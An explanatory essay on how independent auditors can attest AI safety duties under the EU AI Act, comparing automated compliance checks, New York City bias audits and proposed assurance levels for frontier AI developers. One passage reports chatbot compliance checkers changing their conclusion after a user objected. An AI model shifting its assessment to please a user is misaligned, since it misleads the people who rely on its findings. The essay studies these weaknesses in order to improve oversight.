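# Verifying AI safety duties that cannot be checked automatically

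## The duties and the outside check

Laws, standards and companies' own published commitments place duties on the people who develop and use artificial intelligence. A program can check some of these duties. For example, if a company must keep a system's logs for six months, a script can check the dates on the stored files. Other duties use words such as "appropriate" or "effectively", and a person has to decide whether the facts meet them. Attestation is one way to give a usable answer to outsiders who cannot check for themselves. An independent auditor tests compliance with a duty against stated criteria and signs a conclusion. Financial auditors have worked this way for more than a century and have experience with evidence that depends on judgement.

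The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains many duties that need this kind of judgement. It bans a few uses of AI and places detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) gives recruitment tools and medical devices as examples. The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out both roles in full. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A company that builds a tool for its own use is both.

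Developers of the most capable general-purpose models face the same difficulty with their own promises. In their published safety frameworks, they commit to testing for dangerous capabilities and applying safeguards that match what they find. An outsider cannot tell from the framework alone whether the safeguards are good enough or whether the developer did what it promised.

### Technical documentation

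A provider must write the technical documentation for a high-risk system before the system goes on the market or into service, and keep it up to date. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the documentation must show that the system complies with the Act's requirements and give authorities and outside certifiers the information they need to assess compliance, "in a clear and comprehensive form". According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, providers must keep the documentation for ten years from the system's release.

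The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists nine headings that the documentation must cover, as far as they apply:

1. a general description of the system, including its purpose, version, user interface and instructions for use;
2. its design and development, including the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the origin and labelling of the training data, an assessment of the oversight measures it needs, and dated and signed test reports;
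3. its monitoring, functioning and control, including its accuracy for specific groups of people and the unintended outcomes that the provider can foresee;
4. the reasons why the chosen performance metrics suit the system;
5. the risk management system;
6. changes over the system's lifecycle;
7. the technical standards applied, or the solutions adopted in their place;
8. a copy of the EU declaration of conformity;
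9. the plan for monitoring performance after release.

Some of these items, such as the signature on a test report, are simple to confirm, but the fourth is much harder. For example, the provider of a hiring tool might measure how often the tool agrees with recruiters' past decisions, and an assessor would then have to judge whether that agreement is a sensible measure of a good ranking.

Small and mid-sized firms may supply the same elements in simplified form, using a template that the Commission must draw up and outside certifiers must accept. Two providers' files may therefore differ greatly in length and both be legally complete.

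### Event logs

High-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these logs should help people identify when the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification. They should also support the provider's monitoring after release and the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

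The Act sets minimum contents for the logs of only one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by features such as their faces. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the database that the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider must work out what level of traceability is "appropriate to the intended purpose". The provider of a hiring tool could therefore leave the reviewer's identity out of the logs without breaching any explicit requirement in Article 12, although this might make a disputed rejection hard to reconstruct.

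The rules on retention are more exact. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Deployers have a parallel duty for the logs they control, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A program still cannot fully check compliance, because six months is only the minimum and the suitable period may be longer. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-market companies have retention policies but often lack proof that those policies cover the AI systems in question and that somebody knows how to retrieve the logs.

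### Human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the amount of oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. A provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the result must enable the people in charge of oversight, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

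- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

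The design has to make these abilities possible, but whether people exercise them depends largely on the deployer, who must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article specifies how long reviewers should spend on a case or how many recommendations they should be expected to change. Reviewers could still approve everything a tool recommends, even if it has a clear screen, a working override and a stop button.

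*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds an imbalance in how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between provider and deployer. It argues that a focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that a duty to enable "awareness" is hard to enforce. The second point matters a good deal to an auditor, because a training certificate can show that a reviewer once heard about automation bias but is weak evidence of how that reviewer behaves late in the afternoon with a queue of cases.

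Companies often offer even less evidence of oversight. The IAPP describes teams that assume an organisational chart is proof. It asks instead for a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the trigger for intervening, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

The Act adds a more easily tested rule for remote biometric identification, but not for hiring tools. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with a possible exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

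### Internal control and notified bodies

Before a high-risk system reaches the market, it must go through a conformity assessment, which demonstrates that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 provides two main routes. Under internal control, the provider does the assessment itself. On the other route, an outside certifier designated by a national authority, called a notified body, assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation.

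The choice between them depends on the kind of system, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment* explains. Harmonised standards, mentioned in the first row below, are European standards written at the Commission's request to support EU legislation. Common specifications are technical specifications that can serve the same purpose.

| High-risk system | Route | Requirements apply from |
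|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | Provider's choice of either route if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses in Annex III, including employment | Internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, Section A | The procedure in the relevant product law, with the AI requirements added | 2 August 2028 |

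Self-assessment is the rule for most systems outside regulated products. The lawmakers explained why in one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start. Professional certifiers were experienced in product safety, and the risks here were of a different nature, so the lawmakers limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can later extend the notified-body route to the other Annex III uses. When it does, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

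A 2026 amendment rewrote the paragraph on products, so a product's assessment must now also cover the provider's quality management system, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 43* shows. A system that falls under both a product law and Annex III follows the product law's procedure.

Neither route checks much of what a deployer does. Conformity assessment covers the requirements for the system, including Articles 11, 12 and 14. The deployer's duties to appoint competent overseers and keep logs are in a separate part of the Act. Even if a notified body examined a hiring tool thoroughly, Article 43 would not require it to check whether a particular employer's reviewers read the applications.

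### When the duties begin

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the starting date for most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. Many guides still give the old date, which was correct when Serban and colleagues cited it in April 2025. The regulation's recitals attribute the delay to late standards and guidance, and to the slow establishment of national authorities.

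The amended Article 113, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the duties from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment among the fields with the earlier date. The new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 11, 12, 14, 19 and 26. The postponement does not mention Section 5, which contains Article 43 on conformity assessment, but there is little to assess until the requirements apply.

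If a system was on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design. The release date of the first unit of a given type and model counts for all later copies, so these are also exempt while the design is unchanged. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. An auditor therefore needs a system's release date and history of changes before deciding which duties apply to it.

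### Company, auditor and reader

An attestation involves three parties. The company owes the duty and produces most of the evidence. The auditor examines that evidence and signs a conclusion with a stated level of confidence. The reader relies on that conclusion to decide, for example, whether to buy a service or open an investigation. The company remains responsible for meeting the duty after the auditor has signed.

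The reader first needs access, but a company will rarely open its logs, test reports and staff records to every customer. Logs about job applicants also contain personal data that the company may have no right to share. Even with access, most readers would not know how to judge a choice of performance metric. The company has the access and the knowledge, but it also has a reason to present itself well. Internal control does not solve that problem, because the provider assesses its own work.

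Public authorities can check a company's account for themselves. The amended Act allows the Commission's AI Office to enter premises, copy records and appoint independent auditors for the systems it supervises. These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model that the same provider developed, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest. However, authorities inspect for their own purposes, and a customer choosing a supplier cannot assume that an authority has inspected it.

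An outside auditor can examine the evidence once on behalf of many readers, without giving them all of it. This helps only if readers have reason to trust the auditor, whom the company usually pays.

### A hiring tool

A hypothetical recruitment agency fills vacancies for other employers. It built a tool for its own use that ranks job applicants and recommends which ones should go forward, so it is both provider and deployer. It first put the tool into service in January 2028, too late for the grace period.

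The tool makes 10,000 recommendations a quarter. Each goes to one of twelve human reviewers, who may accept or overturn it. If they share the work evenly, each reviewer handles about 833 recommendations a quarter, or roughly 13 a working day.

The law lets the agency assess the tool itself, because employment falls under internal control. Its clients want more than the agency's word, so the agency asks an auditor to attest all three duties for one quarter: that the technical documentation is good enough, that the logs would allow someone to establish what happened in a given case, and that the reviewers' oversight works. The attestation is mainly for the clients, but rejected applicants also have an interest in it. The agency must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them, but the notice need not include evidence of how carefully a reviewer looked at their case.

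The auditor has a practical reason to start early. If the agency keeps its logs for only the six-month minimum, entries from the first day of the quarter will be deleted about three months after the quarter ends. If the auditor hasn't copied the logs by then, the record of the 10,000 recommendations will be incomplete.

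## Sorting what software can check from what needs judgement

The auditor of the hiring tool has to examine a technical file, the logs of 10,000 recommendations and the work of twelve reviewers. Software can do part of this faster and more thoroughly than a person. However, a duty such as keeping adequate logs is too broad to hand over whole, because a script can settle some of it in seconds and the rest needs an expert. The auditor can separate the parts by asking four questions about each duty:

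1. Existence: does the required thing exist?
2. Form: does it have the required format, fields, dates and signatures?
3. Content: is what it contains true and complete?
4. Effect: does it achieve what the duty is for?

For each question, the auditor notes what evidence would answer it and tries to write a pass/fail rule before looking at that evidence. A program can apply the rule if it contains no word that needs interpreting and the evidence is in files the program can read. Some rules work only after someone has picked a number, so the auditor records who picked it and why, and the program then applies the rule. If the rule still contains a word such as "suitable", or depends on facts that aren't recorded in any file, a person has to judge.

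A program can confirm, for example, that the stop button mentioned in Article 14 exists, that it appears on every reviewer's screen and that each use leaves a log entry. Someone has to press the button to find out whether the instructions describe it correctly. Reviewers would press it when the tool goes wrong only if they noticed the problem, and no setting in the software shows whether they would.

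The table applies the four questions to the hiring tool's three duties.

| Question | Technical documentation | Event logs | Human oversight | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is a file for the version in service | There is an entry for each of the 10,000 recommendations | There is a named reviewer and a working override | Almost entirely |
| Form | The file has the Annex IV headings, and the test reports have dates and signatures | Fields are filled in, times are valid and files go back at least six months | Every recommendation waits for a reviewer's decision | Almost entirely |
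| Content | The description of the training data is accurate, and the reasons for the chosen metrics are sound | Entries match what happened, and nothing important is missing | Reviewers have the competence and authority that staff records describe | In part, by comparing records |
| Effect | An assessor can tell from the file whether the tool complies | An outsider can establish what happened in a disputed case | Reviewers catch the tool's mistakes | Rarely |

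A person may have to decide whether even a missing heading is a fault, because Annex IV applies only as far as its headings are relevant. Software can also help check content by comparing records. For example, it can compare the number of log entries with the agency's database of applications, or the version number in the documentation with the version in service. This exposes contradictions but misses any error that both records share.

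Computer security specialists have sorted their checks in a similar way. *Testable Controls and Security Capabilities for Continuous Monitoring* (Takamura and Licata, 2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a method for identifying the security measures that can be tested automatically. It calls automation "desired but not easily achieved". It also allows a hybrid process, in which a system detects a possible failure and an authorised person verifies it. Similarly, the auditor of the hiring tool could use a script to flag every log entry that has no final decision, then find out whether the reviewer skipped the case or the applicant withdrew.

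### Existing lists of checks

Auditors can take some checks from *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025), which sorts the Act's requirements into eleven groups and attaches verification methods to each. It classes each method as a control or a test. Controls are safeguards in an organisation's processes, such as documentation practices, while tests measure how a system behaves.

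The balance between tests and controls varies widely. For technical robustness, five of the seven methods are tests, including stress testing and simulated attacks. All seven methods for human oversight and all four for record-keeping are controls, while one of the five for documentation is a test. The oversight methods include confirming that an operator can take control of the system and that tamper-evident logs record its actions. None measures how often overseers catch errors. Buscemi and colleagues do not present the mapping as exhaustive, and an auditor who uses it for oversight would also have to assess whether that oversight is effective.

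*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how far automation gets on individual questions. It describes a framework that looks for compliance gaps in companies' answers to questionnaires, tested on 41 items from nine AI systems. To check log retention, the framework compares the period the company states with the six-month minimum. It got every case right, whereas a method that matched texts by similarity scored 0.23 on a scale where 1 means no missed gaps and no false alarms.

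Driouich and colleagues note that an assessor can evaluate an interface's design only on a running or tested system. Their framework uses a language model where answers are ambiguous. It scored 0.68 at judging whether overseers had the information and competence they needed, partly because the evidence for this varies so much between fields.

The framework's result on retention was perfect, but it checks only the stated period, not the logs. If the hiring agency answered "six months" while a storage setting deleted its logs after 90 days, the answer would pass. A script that reads the dates on the files would catch this.

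*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) groups documentation with cybersecurity, data protection and accuracy as matters that assessors could test by defining standards and quality thresholds. This works for checking that the documents exist and have the required form, and for any content where a standard specifies what is enough. It does not yet work for the reasons behind a performance metric, because assessors have no threshold for judging whether those reasons are sound. Language models can offer an opinion on such passages, but *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models in this role, gives them a single technical document per system, while human assessors may also consult other records and question the company.

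### Why some questions resist software

The most obvious obstacle is wording that sets no number. Article 14 calls for "appropriate" interface tools and for oversight measures "commensurate with the risks". A program can calculate how long reviewers spend on each application, but it cannot check whether that is long enough until somebody sets a minimum. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that a company could justify whatever it had done as the best possible option. Technical standards may eventually supply some of the missing numbers, but until then someone has to choose them.

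Software cannot check facts that were never recorded. A log entry can show that a reviewer accepted a recommendation at 14:32, but not whether she read the application first. Similarly, a program can find a statement in the file that trained staff labelled the data, but it cannot find out who did the labelling. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, believe that algorithms will eventually manage all legal compliance, but they accept that verifying facts from untrusted suppliers is an open problem, especially when the verifier has no direct access to the data or model.

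Completeness is also difficult because it depends on what the record is for. Suppose each entry in the agency's log contains the time, the application number, the tool's score and the final decision. That is enough for an engineer who wants to know whether the tool was running, but not for a rejected applicant who wants to know who confirmed the rejection and what that person saw on the screen. A program can easily find an empty field, but it can detect a missing field only if someone has already decided that the log should have it.

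Finally, effects depend on people. Given the same screen and override button, one reviewer may question the tool's recommendations while another approves them all. Langer and colleagues point out that the Act's oversight requirements involve psychological matters, such as whether people understand a system's limits and recognise their own automation bias. A checklist can include "has received adequate training", but whoever ticks the box must decide what "adequate" means. Measuring the effect means observing how people respond to the tool's errors, which is a task for the later work on oversight.

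### The case for automation

Auditors need not do everything by hand. Marino and Lane argue that manual compliance work cannot keep up with modern AI systems, which contain many components from different suppliers and change so often that a system may already be different by the time a team finishes assessing it. They propose an automated inspector that diagnoses breaches and an automated mechanic that repairs them, running in a loop throughout a system's life. They concede that the plan depends on turning legal requirements into clear predictions of compliance or non-compliance, and that real "gray areas" would jeopardize it.

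*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) is the strongest practical case so far. It turns the Act's technical requirements into 43 pass/fail criteria that run as part of a company's software release process. Some run before release, some must pass for the release to go ahead, and others run while the system is in use. Nine criteria cover robustness, eight cover risk management, and data records, oversight and logging have seven each. The other five cover monitoring outputs for problems such as bias. Each check leaves a record that identifies the relevant article of the Act.

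The framework deals with vague words by making the company declare a number and justify it. For robustness, the rule is:

threshold = the higher of (floor) and (baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the performance the provider claimed in its technical documentation. The tolerance is the largest drop from the baseline that the provider declares acceptable. The floor is a minimum taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, an official standard. The system passes if its measured result reaches the threshold. The company must record all three inputs with their sources, so an assessor can see and dispute them. This is an advantage over a manual audit in which the auditor never writes the number down.

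Paul and Nandy tried the framework on two systems that companies were using. One was a chatbot for regulated advice, which handled 12,000 queries a day and counted as high-risk. A team of lawyers and engineers had audited it by hand in 72 hours and confirmed eight problems. The framework found the same eight in 18 hours of work, 14 of which people spent reviewing the failures it flagged. On the other system, which wrote marketing copy, it matched all four of the manual audit's findings.

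One of the chatbot's problems shows why continuous checks are useful. The company repeatedly rebuilt the chatbot's document collection without reassessing the risks. Over six weeks and three rebuilds, the rate of false statements on a fixed set of questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. An automated comparison of the files detected the first rebuild, whereas a quarterly auditor could easily have arrived after the damage was done.

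### What the 18 hours show

The saving came mostly from gathering evidence. People still did more than three quarters of the remaining work, which consisted of interpreting results. The saving is a good reason for an auditor to use such tools, but it is not evidence that the tools can replace human judgement.

Much of the judgement moves to an earlier stage, when someone chooses the inputs. Suppose the hiring agency's documentation claims that the tool gives an applicant the same ranking in 95% of tests when the wording of the CV changes. A measured result of 91% fails if the tolerance is three percentage points, which sets the threshold at 92%, but passes if the tolerance is five points, which sets it at 90%. The agency could also have got a threshold of 90% by keeping the three-point tolerance and claiming 93%. A provider that expects this check therefore has a reason to make modest claims.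 The floor, 88% in this example, limits how far it can lower the threshold this way, but where no suitable benchmark exists, someone has to choose the floor as well. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their thresholds currently rest on expert judgement.

A program can calculate how large a sample should be, but a person has to decide which calculation the duty calls for. The chatbot's staff checked 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, and the framework flagged this as far too few to detect a 5% "quality deviation" with 95% confidence. If that phrase means that 5% of answers are faulty, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty answer, and a sample of 50 would have a 92% chance. If it means measuring the rate of faulty answers to within five percentage points, the sample may need to contain several hundred answers.

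The comparison with the manual audit covers only two systems, and Paul and Nandy call for trials in healthcare, law enforcement and education. Even where the framework and the audit agree, both could have missed the same problem, particularly if both relied on the same interpretation of the Act. A harder trial would set the criteria first and then apply them to systems containing faults that the framework's designers did not know about.

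The oversight results need the most careful reading, because the criteria can show that oversight is absent or understaffed, but passing them does not show that it works. The seven criteria check, among other things, that high-stakes actions wait for human approval, that the system logs interventions and that there are enough reviewers for the queue. The hiring agency could pass all of these, since every recommendation waits for a reviewer, the logs record each decision, and about 13 cases a day is a manageable load. It would still pass if all twelve reviewers accepted every recommendation without opening the application. The criteria did catch a serious failure at the chatbot company, where every answer went out without review.

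The framework also leaves out some duties. It covers only Articles 8 to 15 and Article 50, on transparency, so an auditor of the hiring tool would have to examine the deployer's duties under Article 26 separately. Paul and Nandy warn that a pass certifies only the criteria in the code, at the thresholds someone set.

### Checkers that rely on the user's answers

Most companies are more likely to come across a simpler tool, the online compliance checker. The user typically answers questions about an AI system, and the checker returns a report on the rules that apply. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined twelve of these tools. They also ran six invented scenarios, including a CV-screening tool, through the eight checkers that use questionnaires, and analysed the 48 resulting reports.

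The checkers were much better at classifying systems than at examining compliance. Ten of the twelve covered the rules on prohibited and high-risk uses, but only five covered technical documentation or human oversight, and four covered record-keeping. This is partly because many were designed only to identify a user's risk category. A company that learned only its category would still know almost nothing about whether it met the three duties.

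Tao and colleagues found no checker that explicitly tested whether the user's answers made sense before drawing a legal conclusion from them. A user who misunderstood a term could get a wrong result without any warning. The checkers' reports were also hard to act on. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a word or phrase that signalled uncertainty or a condition, such as "may". Some of this caution is reasonable, because the law depends on facts that a questionnaire cannot establish. A more useful report would name the missing fact and explain how it would change the answer.

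Chatbot-style checkers were also inconsistent. Given the same scenario, one called the system prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its conclusion after the user objected. A company could exploit this by rephrasing its description until it got the answer it wanted. Tao and colleagues conclude that users should treat the checkers as "first-pass orientation tools" and not as evidence of compliance.

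These findings show how much an automated check depends on where the program gets its facts. They do not refute *Governance-as-Code*, which works mainly from a system's own files and test results. A report from an online checker would give the auditor little more than the hiring agency's own description of itself in a new format. Results from automated checks on the tool would be more useful, if the auditor confirmed which version was checked, who set the thresholds and whether anyone had changed them during the quarter.

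## Setting criteria and choosing the level of assurance

An auditor cannot conclude that documentation is "good enough" until somebody has decided what that means. The auditor of the hiring tool therefore needs a criterion for each duty, which is a test fixed before the work starts, and a level of confidence to state in the report. These are separate choices, so an auditor can be very sure that a company passed a weak test.

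### Turning a duty into a test

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) defines audit criteria as verifiable or observable conditions that a system must jointly meet to comply with a law or standard. The conditions must let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence the auditor can obtain.

For human oversight, the auditor can start with the duty's purpose. In hiring, one aim is to make sure wrong recommendations are corrected, so the auditor can measure the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch. Someone then has to set a minimum share, a measurement period and a confidence level, and the audit report should state those choices.

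ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial accounts, lists five qualities of suitable criteria:

- **Relevance:** the result helps the intended readers make a decision.
- **Completeness:** the criteria omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to change that decision.
- **Reliability:** different assessors reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances.
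- **Neutrality:** the criteria do not favour one answer.
- **Understandability:** the intended readers can follow the result.

The main US standards are also based on ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued* (2016). The US list is shorter: relevance, completeness, objectivity and measurability. Objectivity corresponds roughly to neutrality, and measurability to reliability.

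It is hard to satisfy all of these at once. The criterion "Every log entry names a reviewer" is reliable because any two assessors will get the same count, but it omits most of what a rejected applicant would want to know. "The logs are adequate" covers everything, but two competent assessors could easily disagree about it.

### Who should set the criteria

US accountants ordinarily treat criteria as suitable if a group of experts established them through a fair process, such as publishing a draft for comment. Otherwise, according to a Journal of Accountancy article on the older US rules, the accountant must check whether the client's criteria have the required qualities, and should decline the work if they do not.

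Lam and colleagues want criteria to be standardised and public, so that readers can see what a system had to pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the leading AI developers in which auditors can define criteria themselves instead of simply validating a company's choices. Public standards make audits easier to compare, but the European standards for high-risk AI are late. Until they arrive, a company can propose criteria, provided the auditor tests whether they are suitable and the main readers can object.

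The company should set its criteria before seeing the results. Suppose the hiring agency learned that its reviewers had caught 48% of wrong recommendations and then announced a minimum of 45%. The pass would show only that the agency had picked a number below its result. The agency could also secure a pass less visibly by choosing a favourable month or leaving out difficult vacancies. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar worry about bias audits, called "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select the data or models that give the most flattering figures. Keeping a dated copy of the criteria, with a record of any later change and the reason for it, makes it much harder to fit the criteria to the results.

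### New York City's bias audits

New York City required audits of hiring tools before the EU's rules applied, but its criteria were exact and too narrow. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated tools used in hiring and promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its rules took effect in July 2023.

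The audits have to compute a few simple statistics for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then calculates:

impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the highest group's rate

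If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a guideline known as the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with the audit requirement.

The law does not require auditors to examine bias by age or disability, or to check whether the tool picks good employees. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, avoids the term "bias audit" because the audits measure only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender.

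Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Of these, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Auditors also calculated the ratios inconsistently because they disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate.

The data were a bigger problem. The rules allow auditors to use test data when there is too little real data, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If a tool selected 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and another 50 applicants of unknown race or sex also belonged to it, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%, depending on how many of those 50 were selected. When Gerchick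 and colleagues assumed, for each group in turn, that all the unknown applicants belonged to it, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest. They consider the first assumption unlikely, but even the second leaves many of the published ratios in doubt.

The rules also let auditors pool data from different employers and jobs, which can hide bias completely. Suppose a tool selects 60% of one group and 40% of another for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance jobs. If equal numbers from each group apply for each job, the pooled impact ratio is 1, even though the ratio for each job is 0.67. Sarah Bana, an economist who studied a real hiring tool, describes roughly this pattern in an interview, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026).

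*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers. Overall, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data. A pooled ratio can therefore be above 0.8 even when some positions show adverse impact. The study does not test the law's audits, because the applications date from 2018 to 2022, before the city's rules took effect, and about 60% of applicants had not stated their race.

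Employers also have considerable control over whether the law applies to them. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer can therefore argue that its tool is not covered because recruiters merely consult it. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a check of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates. Some employers may have had no covered tool, so the missing reports do not prove that they broke the law. The researchers also suspected that employers were withholding unfavourable audits, since publishing one could invite a discrimination lawsuit.

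In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement. DLA Piper reports that DCWP checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaints line did not reach DCWP. DCWP had also not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so the criteria were not the only cause.

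DCWP accepted most of the recommendations, including interviews and tool demonstrations where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, reports that the department now has more money and staff, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but they will be just as narrow unless the city also changes what auditors must measure.

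### Four kinds of outside report

Once the criteria are settled, the company and the auditor have to agree on what kind of report the readers need. The first three rows below are services that accountants offer, called examination, review and agreed-upon procedures in the US. The last is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI.

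| Report | Work done | Typical wording | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Enough testing to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to a low level | "In our opinion, the company complied with the criteria in all material respects" | The company very probably met the criteria in the stated period |
| Limited assurance | Less testing, often mainly questions and analysis of figures | "Nothing came to our attention" to suggest a material failure | The auditor saw no sign of serious failure, but might have found one with more work |
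| Agreed-upon procedures | Only the steps that the client and auditor agreed | "We compared 50 log entries with the database and 48 matched" | Those facts alone, because the auditor gives no overall conclusion |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | A check of documents and readiness, then an audit of the system in practice, with yearly follow-up visits | "The management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001" for a stated scope | The organisation has a working process for managing AI |

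The hiring agency's clients could learn from a certificate that the agency assigns responsibilities and reviews its risks, but not whether reviewers caught the tool's mistakes last quarter. Agreed-upon procedures suit a reader with the expertise to interpret raw findings, such as a large client with its own audit department. Most of the agency's clients want a conclusion, and they will rely on it when deciding whom to interview, so the auditor aims for reasonable assurance.

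The auditor must also decide whether to measure compliance directly or check the company's own measurements. Lam and colleagues based their method on checking, partly because an auditor who runs the tests may be a poor judge of how rigorous they were, though they accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. If the agency has never measured how many errors its reviewers catch, someone has to run a test because there are no measurements to check.

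### Assurance levels for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for the companies that build the most capable models. Each level adds to the evidence that the previous one requires.

| Level | Typical length | Evidence needed | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test access to several versions of a model, an overview of its safeguards, written statements from the company and interviews with key staff | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
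| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper access to key systems, samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across departments and repeats of some company tests | Problems outside the samples and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data, relevant internal messages and records of computing power, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
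| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

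These levels differ from the accountants' levels in what they cover. Accountants can give either limited or reasonable assurance on the same statement, depending on how much work they do. A higher AAL also covers more of the company, from a single system at AAL-1 to all its activities at AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues combine work and coverage in one scale because of what they call abstraction errors, where an audit is right about the part it examined but wrong about the whole. For example, a company's main product may be well controlled while a riskier model runs internally.

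A high level of assurance does not make up for a vague criterion. One sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that the auditor found no evidence that a system "can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Readers need to know what success rate counts as "reliably", and giving the auditor more access to the company's records would not settle that.

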